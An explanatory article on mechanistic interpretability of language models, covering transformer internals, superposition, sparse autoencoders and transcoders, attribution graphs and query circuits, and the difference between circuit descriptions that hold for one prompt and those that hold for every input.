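# Input-independent circuit descriptions of language models: what they are, why they are hard to obtain, and what narrower studies can do

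## Transformers, features and circuits

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Engineers design the architecture and the training process, and training then adjusts billions of numbers called weights. The procedure the model uses to compute its probabilities exists only as those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out this procedure, a job researchers often compare to recovering source code from a compiled program. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of articles from the company that makes the Claude models, began as an attempt to turn language models into programs that a person could follow.

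Interpretability researchers usually explain a model's behaviour with a circuit, roughly a wiring diagram of the internal parts that together produce it. Most circuit work on language models covers only one prompt or one small dataset. An input-independent circuit description would hold for every input the model might receive, as source code does for a program. Such a description is hard to write because of the details of how these models compute.

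### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For example, given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the model should predict "Rome" at the last position, where the token is "in".

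The model first looks up the token in a table, called the embedding, to get a vector. This vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage it contains no information about Rome or the Colosseum, because "in" gets the same vector in every sentence, apart from any marking of position.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Heads and MLPs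 never overwrite the vector. They add to it:

$$x_{mid} = x + \sum_h head_h(x), \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + MLP(x_{mid})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Rome" has the highest probability.

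Because the residual stream is a sum, we can split the final vector into the embedding and what each head and MLP added, then calculate how much each part contributes to the logit for "Rome". We can also multiply the matrix one component uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later component uses to read from it. Elhage and colleagues call the product a virtual weight. It is a fixed connection strength between the two components, however many layers separate them. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read, complicates this slightly because the scale varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues leave it out, on the grounds that everything except the scale can be folded into the neighbouring matrices.

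The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so the whole model is one matrix product, $W_U W_E$. This product is a table that can be read without a prompt and gives a score for every possible successor of every token. The best such table approximates how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### Where to read and what to copy

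A table of successors can't use an earlier mention of the Colosseum to predict the next token, because it treats each position alone. Attention heads move information between positions, and each head consists of two separable calculations.

One calculation fixes how much the head takes from each position. The head multiplies the current position's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position up to and including the current one by $W_K$ to get keys. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies softmax, so that the results are positive and add up to one. These numbers are the attention pattern. The other calculation fixes what the head takes. Each position's vector goes through two further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the head adds up the results in the proportions that the pattern gives:

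$$A_{ts} = softmax_s\big((W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)\big), \qquad head(x)_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

Here $t$ is the position that receives information and $s$ is the position that supplies it. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only act together, as do $W_V$ and $W_O$, so researchers call the first pair the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and the second pair its OV circuit, which determines what it copies. In the Colosseum prompt, a useful head would have a QK circuit that puts weight on the landmark's position and an OV circuit that carries information about the landmark forward.

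Elhage and colleagues did this for toy models with one attention layer and no MLPs. Each head in these models reduces to two tables over pairs of tokens, which show its behaviour directly, including its bugs. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK table links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". No entry involves all three words at once, so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues saw such bugs frequently. They also note that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

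The split also permits a technique that much later work depends on. Researchers run the model once to record all the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, which is easy to analyse. The analysis covers what information moved, but not why the heads attended where they did.

### Neurons, features and superposition

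Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their toy models partly because they had much less success understanding MLPs. The natural unit of an MLP is the neuron, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. One neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers found no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

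Researchers therefore look for a better unit, the feature. A feature is usually described as a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input), and the activation vector moves along that direction when the feature is present. A single neuron is one direction among many in this space. There is no settled definition of which directions count as features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three working definitions without committing firmly to any, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the definition is still being revised as the tools develop.

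The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation from the explanation. I think this is right, because neurons would also look mixed in a network that had room for all its features but stored them along directions that don't line up with the neurons.

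A small example shows how overlapping storage can work. Five feature directions lie in a plane, evenly spaced at 72 degrees, and each feature is read by taking a dot product along its direction. When one feature is fully active, its own reading is 1, and each of its two neighbours gives a false reading of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero leaves only the active feature. But if two features with a third between them are both fully active, the third reads 0.62 and passes the filter, while the two active features read 0.19 each and are set to zero. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

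Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that trained networks behave this way. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, and they varied how often each feature was zero. With five features that were usually active and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, networks began to store extra ones, with some interference between them. The result is firm for toy networks, but the same researchers say it is very unclear how much of it carries over to real ones. Olah and colleagues had already seen suggestive evidence in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that specifically detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

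### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without a list to start from. The most popular approach is sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that takes an activation vector, expands it into a much longer list of numbers, and rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and activity in the long list, so that each vector becomes a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then collect the texts on which an entry is most active and try to name what they have in common. In October 2023 Anthropic extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in this way.

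An autoencoder trained before an MLP and another trained after it provide a vocabulary for what goes in and what comes out. How the MLP gets from one to the other remains a matter of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder deals with this by imitating the MLP itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same architecture as for an autoencoder and change the training target:

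$$z = ReLU(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$$loss = \|MLP(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, whereas an autoencoder would be trained to match $x$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises feature activity. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it does. One can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace connections between features, with a fixed weight for each direct connection.

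Dunefsky and colleagues checked whether transcoder features were harder to interpret than autoencoder features. They examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on the language model Pythia-410M. Without knowing which features came from which, they judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's to be interpretable. The samples are small, so the two are best treated as about equally interpretable.

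Substitutes of this sort do not fully reproduce what they replace. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4. The model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers at once. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions.

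### What "circuit" means

Olah and colleagues (2020) used "circuit" to mean a set of features together with the weights that connect them in the original network. For example, InceptionV1 has early, crude curve detectors that feed later, better ones. The weights between two detectors of the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid in which the positive values trace the curve. Detectors for opposite orientations inhibit each other. The researchers then set all the weights by hand from their understanding of the algorithm, and the handmade detectors substantially mimicked the learned ones, though many smaller weights remained unexplained. This kind of account describes the network rather than its response to a particular picture, and researchers can test it by editing a weight and predicting what changes.

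Researchers studying language models mostly took a different approach. They picked a task, treated whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and measured which parts the model needed for the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit in this looser sense as a sparse subset of components or connections that, when preserved, recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on the task under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure. This definition doesn't require an explanation of the weights. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead defines circuits as features linked by weights, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts either components or features as a circuit's nodes.

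The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring how much worse the model performs. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros or, in mean ablation, with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Zeros can also push the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes this problem as inherent to the method.

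Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one activation with its saved counterpart, and measure how far the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching components that register that the text is English, or that it concerns a location, doesn't shift the answer, because both prompts have those properties.

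The direction of the pasting matters too. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run (noising) reveals what the behaviour needs, while putting activations from the original prompt into the altered run (denoising) reveals what is enough to restore it. If a component C responds only when A and B are both active, noising exposes all three, but denoising one component at a time exposes only C. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising exposes all three and noising does not. Real models contain such redundancy. Some attention heads take over when researchers disable another head, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was.

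Heimersheim and Nanda also state that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts the researcher chose. Newer methods are still restricted in this way, though to varying degrees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns one circuit per task, as a complement to methods that draw one graph per prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example in which patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. English surnames might also activate the later feature on prompts that nobody tried, and on other prompts the Polish feature might be active while the later one is inactive. A description that settled such cases in advance would have to come from something that stays the same across prompts, most obviously the weights. The weights are enough for a one-layer toy model, but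 it is an open question whether anyone can describe a full-sized language model's computation once for all inputs.

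## What makes a description input-dependent or input-independent

A description of a model's computation is input-dependent if its author claims it only for a given prompt or set of prompts, and input-independent if its author claims it for every input. For example, "On the Colosseum prompt, this head carried information about the landmark to the last position" is input-dependent. "Whenever this feature is active, it adds half of its activation to the input of that later feature" is input-independent, and a single prompt on which the feature did something else would refute it.

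### The claim and the evidence for it

A description can apply to all text even if the data behind it comes from only a few prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example in their "blind case studies". They picked transcoder features at random in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one detects without reading any text that activates it. They could see which features were active at a given position in a prompt, and they could compute anything from the weights. For one feature, the clues were an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, in that order, so they guessed that it detects semicolons in citations. They then read one of the prompts and found the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Their guess covers all text, although the evidence came from two prompts and the feature's strongest examples.

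A claim can also be narrower than the data behind it. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) explains a model's answer to one question, but it finds many of its explanations by running the model on reworded versions of that question.

Some work uses no data. In one experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the solver gets the middle layers of a small language model and must work out what kind of text the model was trained on. The solver may analyze the weights in any way but may not run the network, even on made-up input vectors.

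In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) combine reading the weights with running the model. Their method, WeightLens, reads a transcoder feature's weights to find tokens that should activate it, keeping only connections far stronger than the feature's other connections. It then runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that fail to activate the feature. They added this check because strong connections in the weights do not always hold across contexts. The result is still input-independent, because the claim is that the token activates the feature in any context, but reading the weights was not enough to establish that claim.

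Even a description computed from "weights alone" usually depends on data indirectly. A transcoder learns its features from the model's activations on text, and Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens to train the largest one for their 18-layer model. The connections between its features are fixed after training, but they may not match the original model on text unlike the training data.

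### A fixed weight times a changing activation

Transcoders make it possible to split a connection into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. The derivation by Dunefsky and colleagues starts from a target feature $t$ in a later layer, with encoder vector $e_t$ and bias $b_t$. The feature reads the residual stream $x$ at its position:

$$z_t = ReLU(e_t \cdot x + b_t)$$

Suppose the feature is active, so that the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and set the bias aside as a constant. What remains is $e_t \cdot x$. Because $x$ is a sum of everything earlier components wrote, the dot product is a sum too, and an earlier MLP that read $x'$ contributes $e_t \cdot MLP(x')$. If the transcoder is a good enough imitation, its output can stand in for the MLP's. That output is a sum of decoder vectors $d_s$, each multiplied by its feature's activation $z_s$, plus another constant.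 Leaving the constant out gives

$$e_t \cdot MLP(x') \approx \sum_s z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

so the contribution of one source feature $s$ to the target is

$$\underbrace{z_s}_{\text{changes with the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_s \cdot e_t)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

If the fixed part is 0.5 and the source's activation is 0, 2 and 10 on three prompts, the source contributes 0, 1 and 5. An input-dependent description gives one of these contributions, while the input-independent description gives the 0.5.

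Whether the target activates depends on more than the 0.5 weight. If the target's bias is −3 and it has no other inputs, its totals on the three prompts are −3, −2 and 2, so it is active only on the third. If another source contributed −4 on that prompt, the target would be inactive there too. A single weight therefore supports only a conditional prediction. Predicting the target's activation requires every weight into the target, its bias and the activations of all its sources.

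The same calculation fails for autoencoder features on either side of an MLP, because the neurons between them switch on and off with the input. A unit increase in the source feature might change the target feature at a rate of 0.5 on one prompt and −0.2 on the next, and neither value holds for the MLP in general.

In a special case, the fixed part can be computed without a source feature, by multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding table. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and Dunefsky and colleagues call the set of scores a de-embedding. For one early feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects mostly Polish surnames.

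Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same factorisation in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* and called the fixed part edge invariance. They argue that if a feature's main source is active again on another input, we can largely expect the feature to be active again too, unless some new source suppresses it. The −4 in the example above represents this kind of suppression.

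### Four scopes

Circuit descriptions in the literature have one of four scopes: one prompt, the dataset for one task, an average over the training distribution, or every possible input.

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scales that layer normalisation uses.
2. They swap the MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder and hold the recorded patterns and scales fixed.
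3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, they add the difference back as a constant, called an error node.
4. They draw a node for each active feature, prompt token, error and likely output token. The edge from source to target is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two.
5. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

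This is the same factorisation, but some of the paths in $w_{s \to t}$ run through attention heads, so they depend on the prompt's attention patterns. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input before the activation threshold. Only about a hundred features are active at each position, but even a short prompt can have millions of edges. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

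For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and then to the output. "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the heads attend, which is held fixed in the graph.

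Before pruning, the modified model reproduces the original's output exactly, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. A better test is to disable a feature in the original model and see whether the downstream features change as the graph predicts. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. This is good support for individual links, though errors in the predicted effects grew considerably over many layers.

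Query circuits also cover one prompt each, but they need no transcoder. Wu and Barez use whole attention heads and MLPs of the original model as nodes. They score each edge by estimating the effect of corrupting what it carries, using a version of the question with the key information removed. They then keep the highest-scoring edges.

Wu and Barez found that scoring edges on a single prompt works poorly for finding circuits. They tested it on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, circuits for single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole task recovered about 65%. They attribute the poor results to noisy scores and to scoring edges one at a time, which misses how the edges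 combine.

To address this, they produce up to nine paraphrases of the question, derive a circuit from each version, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original question. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on that question, and 0 means that its error is at least as large as the change in the model's result when the question is corrupted. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, circuits with 1.3% of the edges of a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.6 on average. Without paraphrases, circuits needed 51.7% of the edges to reach the same score.

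Some of the improvement may be luck, because the method picks the best circuit by the same score it reports. A separate test makes this less of a concern. On 32 prompts that elicited gender stereotypes from GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez switched off the gender-related features they found in each prompt's best and worst circuits. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for those from the worst.

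A task circuit describes a model's computation on a dataset of prompts. The usual method scores each edge by its average effect over all the prompts, so an edge that matters on only a few of them gets a low score. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead finds the most important components for each prompt separately and keeps those that appear in at least a chosen share of the prompts. Both methods produce one circuit for the task, and testing is needed to determine whether it holds on other data.

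At the third scope, researchers multiply each fixed weight by a statistic of how active the two features it connects are over a large body of text. Ameisen and colleagues describe two versions, ERA and TWERA. At the fourth scope, researchers use the weights without these statistics.

The connection with weight 0.5 looks different at each scope. Suppose the three prompts above make up a task dataset, and the training distribution consists of these three and 97 others on which the source is inactive. Suppose also that the target is active on all 100 prompts.

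| Scope | Typical method | Result for the connection |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Attribution graph, query circuit | 0, 1 or 5, depending on the prompt |
| One task dataset | Task circuit | 2 on average |
| Training distribution | Data-weighted connection strength | 0.06 on average |
| Every possible input | Weights alone | 0.5 |

The two averages differ by a factor of more than 30 although the model is the same, because they also measure how often the source is active in the data. (Actual task circuits score an edge by its effect on the model's answer, which this example simplifies.)

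Researchers don't use the words "local" and "global" consistently for these scopes. Wu and Barez call task circuits global, in contrast to circuits for one query. Ameisen and colleagues reserve "global weights" for connections that don't depend on the prompt. Ge and colleagues call a circuit local if it explains a feature in the middle of the model, and end-to-end if it explains the output. One of their local circuits explains a GPT-2 small feature that is active inside square brackets. A feature for the opening bracket activates it, mostly through one attention head, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses it. Ge and colleagues traced both kinds of circuit on particular inputs, and they state that the analysis may not generalise to other settings. In the terms used here, both kinds are input-dependent, although they contain fixed weights.

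Ge and colleagues also found that two prompts can share a circuit at one level of detail and not at another. They compared the Mary and John prompt with a version that begins "When John and Mary went to the store". The answer is "Mary" in both cases, and both circuits use the same attention heads, but their features are completely different. When "Mary" comes second, the model relies on a feature for a name that follows "and". When "Mary" comes first, that feature doesn't help, and the model instead uses a feature for the likely main topic of the text.

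The comparison by Ge and colleagues complicates the claim in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) that models do not construct circuits for each input. The paper describes circuits as stable structures in the weights, with the same components identifying the indirect object whether the names are Mary and John or Alice and Bob. The weights are the same for every input, and the comparison agrees with the claim at the level of attention heads. At the level of features, however, changing the order of the names was enough to change the circuit. An input-independent description of this behaviour would have to include both circuits and the condition that selects between them.

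### Testing the definition

An input-independent description is like the source code of a program with branches, which is the same for every input although each input runs only some of the lines. The description can include parts that are inactive on most prompts, as nearly all transcoder features are. An attribution graph is more like a log of the lines that ran for one input.

A lookup table that paired every possible prompt with the model's output would hold for every input too, but it would not describe the computation, because it would not show how the model gets from prompt to output. The table would also be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens.

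Tables are more useful for parts of a model on a small domain. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activity of individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each plot completely describes what the feature computes on that domain, but it is still input-dependent by the definition above because it covers only those 10,000 prompts.

One could draw an attribution graph for every prompt and merge them all. If each edge keeps a label for the prompt it came from, the result is another lookup table, this time of logs. Without the labels, the merged graph no longer shows when each edge applies. For example, it might link a source to a target at strengths of 0, 1 and 5 without indicating which strength to expect on a new prompt. Dividing each strength by the source's activation would recover the 0.5, but that number was already available from the weights.

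In practice, one can merge only the graphs of prompts somebody has tried, and graphs vary systematically with the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits traced on single prompts in Gemma-2 2B cluster by the prompt's language, so a collection in one language could miss much of what the model does in another. Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are suppressed when the model recognises a name. This suppression helps explain why the model answers, but the suppressed features have no nodes in the graph.

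The last case is a weight that matters only on inputs that never occur. Whether a description can leave it out and still be correct for every input depends on what "never" means. If no sequence of tokens can make the source and target active together, and the weight is not itself what keeps the target inactive, then the description can. If the combination is only absent from the text that researchers have looked at, leaving the weight out restricts the description to the third scope. Nobody can check every sequence for a large model, so it is often impossible to tell which of the two applies.

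The difference matters because people write strange prompts on purpose. Ameisen and colleagues tried a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A description that holds only for ordinary text may not cover the prompts that someone worried about misuse most wants to understand.

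### What each kind is good for

The main advantage of an input-independent description is that it covers prompts nobody has tried. In the citation study, Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights to check whether a feature in the middle of the model detects only Polish surnames or English ones too. One of its two strongest fixed connections from the first layer came from a feature for Eastern European name endings such as "kowski", and the other from a feature for English surnames such as "Burnett". They concluded that the middle feature detects surnames generally, without having to think of prompts with English names.

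The fixed weights were also informative about a known behaviour of GPT-2 small, which favours later years when completing "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the features most involved and their strongest fixed connections through one attention head. These connections came from features whose top tokens included two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The researchers had used prompts to choose the features and the head, so they did not search the weights from scratch.

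An input-independent argument can also rule behaviour out. Ameisen and colleagues give one about addition. Suppose a feature's input is some function of the first number plus some function of the second, plus a constant. Then its inputs on four sums must satisfy

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature is then also active on 1+3 or 2+4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" in general. The model needs an intermediate step, and the researchers found features that provide one, such as a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. No number of attribution graphs could prove that a single feature has this limit, because an untested prompt could always be an exception.

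A single-prompt description is better at explaining a particular answer. A doctor who asks why a model recommended surgery for one patient needs to know which connections mattered for that patient, and she can't tell from the fixed weight of 0.5 whether the contribution was 0, 1 or 5. Averaging over prompts can also hide that contribution. When Wu and Barez averaged edge scores over a question and its paraphrases, the resulting circuits were no better than those from the question alone. They suggest that averaging lowers the scores of edges that are crucial only to the original wording. A single-prompt description can also use the attention patterns the model produced on that prompt, and a pruned graph has few enough nodes for a person to go through.

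Ameisen and colleagues consider input-independent description the goal for the field as a whole. Their "North Star" is an object with "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". This means that a unit has to mean the same thing wherever it is active, and an edge between two units has to hold on every input. They say their own work falls short because an attribution graph is valid only locally.

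They also tried examining the fixed weights between transcoder features directly. In principle, these weights would give a complete wiring diagram of the replacement model, though not necessarily of the original. For addition, most of the connections made sense once they restricted the analysis to features that are active on sums. Outside such cases, they found the connections hard to understand. Many of the strongest ones link features with no obvious relation, and the fixed weights leave out any effect one feature has on another through attention heads.

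## Connections that change with the input

The fixed weights between transcoder features connect only features at the same position. A feature can affect features at other positions only if an attention head carries its output there. In the Colosseum prompt, everything the last position receives about the landmark comes through attention heads.

### Attention as a third factor

Suppose a source feature at position $s$ has activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and a target feature at position $t$ has encoder vector $e_t$. A head that reads from $s$ multiplies what it finds by $W_O W_V$ and by the attention weight $A_{ts}$. The source's contribution to the target through this head is therefore

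$$\underbrace{z_s}_{\text{changes}} \times \underbrace{A_{ts}}_{\text{changes}} \times \underbrace{(e_t \cdot W_O W_V\, d_s)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

Suppose a source at position $s$ has an activation of 4 and a fixed weight of 1.0 to its target. If the head's attention weight on $s$ is 0.9, the source contributes 3.6 to the target. If the attention weight is 0.05, it contributes 0.2. With a bias of −2 and no other inputs, the target is active in the first case and inactive in the second, although the source is equally active in both.

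The fixed weight still sets a limit. Attention weights add up to one, so this head can never deliver more than 4 from sources with an activation of 4, however many positions contain them. This limit holds for every input, but it doesn't determine how much between 0 and 4 the head delivers on a particular one.

Heads can also act in sequence, and each one multiplies the contribution by another attention weight. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through one head or skip them all at each layer, so there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible routes across five layers.

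### What a frozen pattern hides

Attribution graphs hold the recorded attention pattern fixed, so the 0.9 becomes a constant and every connection stays linear. But the graph then cannot show why the value is 0.9, and Ameisen and colleagues report that on many prompts this makes their graphs "essentially useless".

One of their examples is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", so it correctly attributes the answer to the presence of "Sally" in the text but explains very little else. Researchers already knew how two-layer attention-only models do this. One head copies information to the position of "Sally" indicating that the previous word was "Aunt". A later head, called an induction head, attends to a position whose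 previous word matches the current one and copies the word at that position. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression here, since earlier methods could recover this mechanism.

The problem is worse when nobody knows the mechanism beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to features on the tokens of option B but omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. If someone swapped the years in options B and C, the frozen pattern would still read from B. The researchers found three "correct answer" features by hand, and interventions showed that these were crucial, but their account of the mechanism involved a good deal of conjecture.

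### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

The attention pattern is itself a function of the weights and the residual stream. Before softmax, the score between two positions is a dot product of a query and a key. If the vector at each position is approximately a sum of features, with activations $z$ and directions $d$, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$score(t,s) \approx \sum_j \sum_k \underbrace{z_j(t)\, z_k(s)}_{\text{changes}}\; \underbrace{(W_Q d_j)\cdot(W_K d_k)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

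Such a function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors separately. The fixed part determines how much feature $j$ at the reading position and feature $k$ at the other position raise or lower the attention score when both are active. For example, if "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt" each have an activation of 2, and their fixed weight is 0.55, the pair adds 2 × 2 × 0.55 = 2.2 to the score.

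In principle, then, the weights contain an input-independent account of where every head reads, but that account is very large. A dictionary of 10 million features gives $10^{14}$ pairs for each head, and at two bytes per number, a single head's table would fill 200 terabytes. A computer can calculate any entry when needed instead of storing the whole table, but researchers still have to find the entries that matter. A single prompt is far easier to study because only about a hundred features are active at each position, which gives about 10,000 pairs between any two positions.

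Even the fixed part is more complicated than the formula. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which alter the query and key calculation according to position, so a pair's weight also depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads. If so, reading one head at a time could be misleading.

Softmax adds a further difficulty because each position's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. If the position above has a score of 2.2 and the only other position has a score of 0, the first receives an attention weight of 0.9. If a third position with a score of 5.14 is added, the first position's score is still 2.2, but its weight falls to 0.05. A complete table of feature pairs would give all three scores correctly, but a reader who looked up only the first pair would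 still overestimate its contribution by a factor of 18.

### The one-layer model as a test case

The smallest model with attention shows how much this competition matters. It has one attention layer and no MLPs, so its features are tokens and its tables are complete. Elhage and colleagues described such a model as a table of bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, combined with several tables of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a pattern "A … B C", such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier A and a current B change the probability that C comes next. They concluded that this description left no "algorithmic mystery" in the model.

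Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a one-layer transformer is not equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams. His counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter. The current token is always Q, so a skip-trigram can only add a bonus for the first letter or a bonus for the second. Let $g$ and $h$ be these bonuses in favour of T over F. Whatever their values,

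$$[g(A)+h(C)] + [g(B)+h(D)] = [g(A)+h(D)] + [g(B)+h(C)]$$

The correct answers require both brackets on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. Adding a constant preference for T or F doesn't help, because the constant appears equally often on both sides.

Shlegeris then gave a one-layer transformer with two heads that solves the task. When the current token is Q, the heads behave as follows:

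| Earlier token | Head 1 score | Head 1 promotes | Head 2 score | Head 2 promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On ACQ, head 1 puts all its attention on C and promotes T, while head 2 attends to A and promotes nothing. On BCQ, the heads swap roles and the model predicts F. Head 1's score for C is 0 in both cases, but C gets all of the head's attention if the string starts with A and none if it starts with B, so the effect of the score can't be determined from that entry alone.

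He also sketched how the same thing might arise in ordinary text. A head might suggest nouns related to those in a news article, but switch off in Python code by attending strongly to Python keywords, which add nothing to its output. A researcher who read only the entries for nouns would miss the off switch. He is therefore sceptical of any attempt to understand models without reference to the data they run on.

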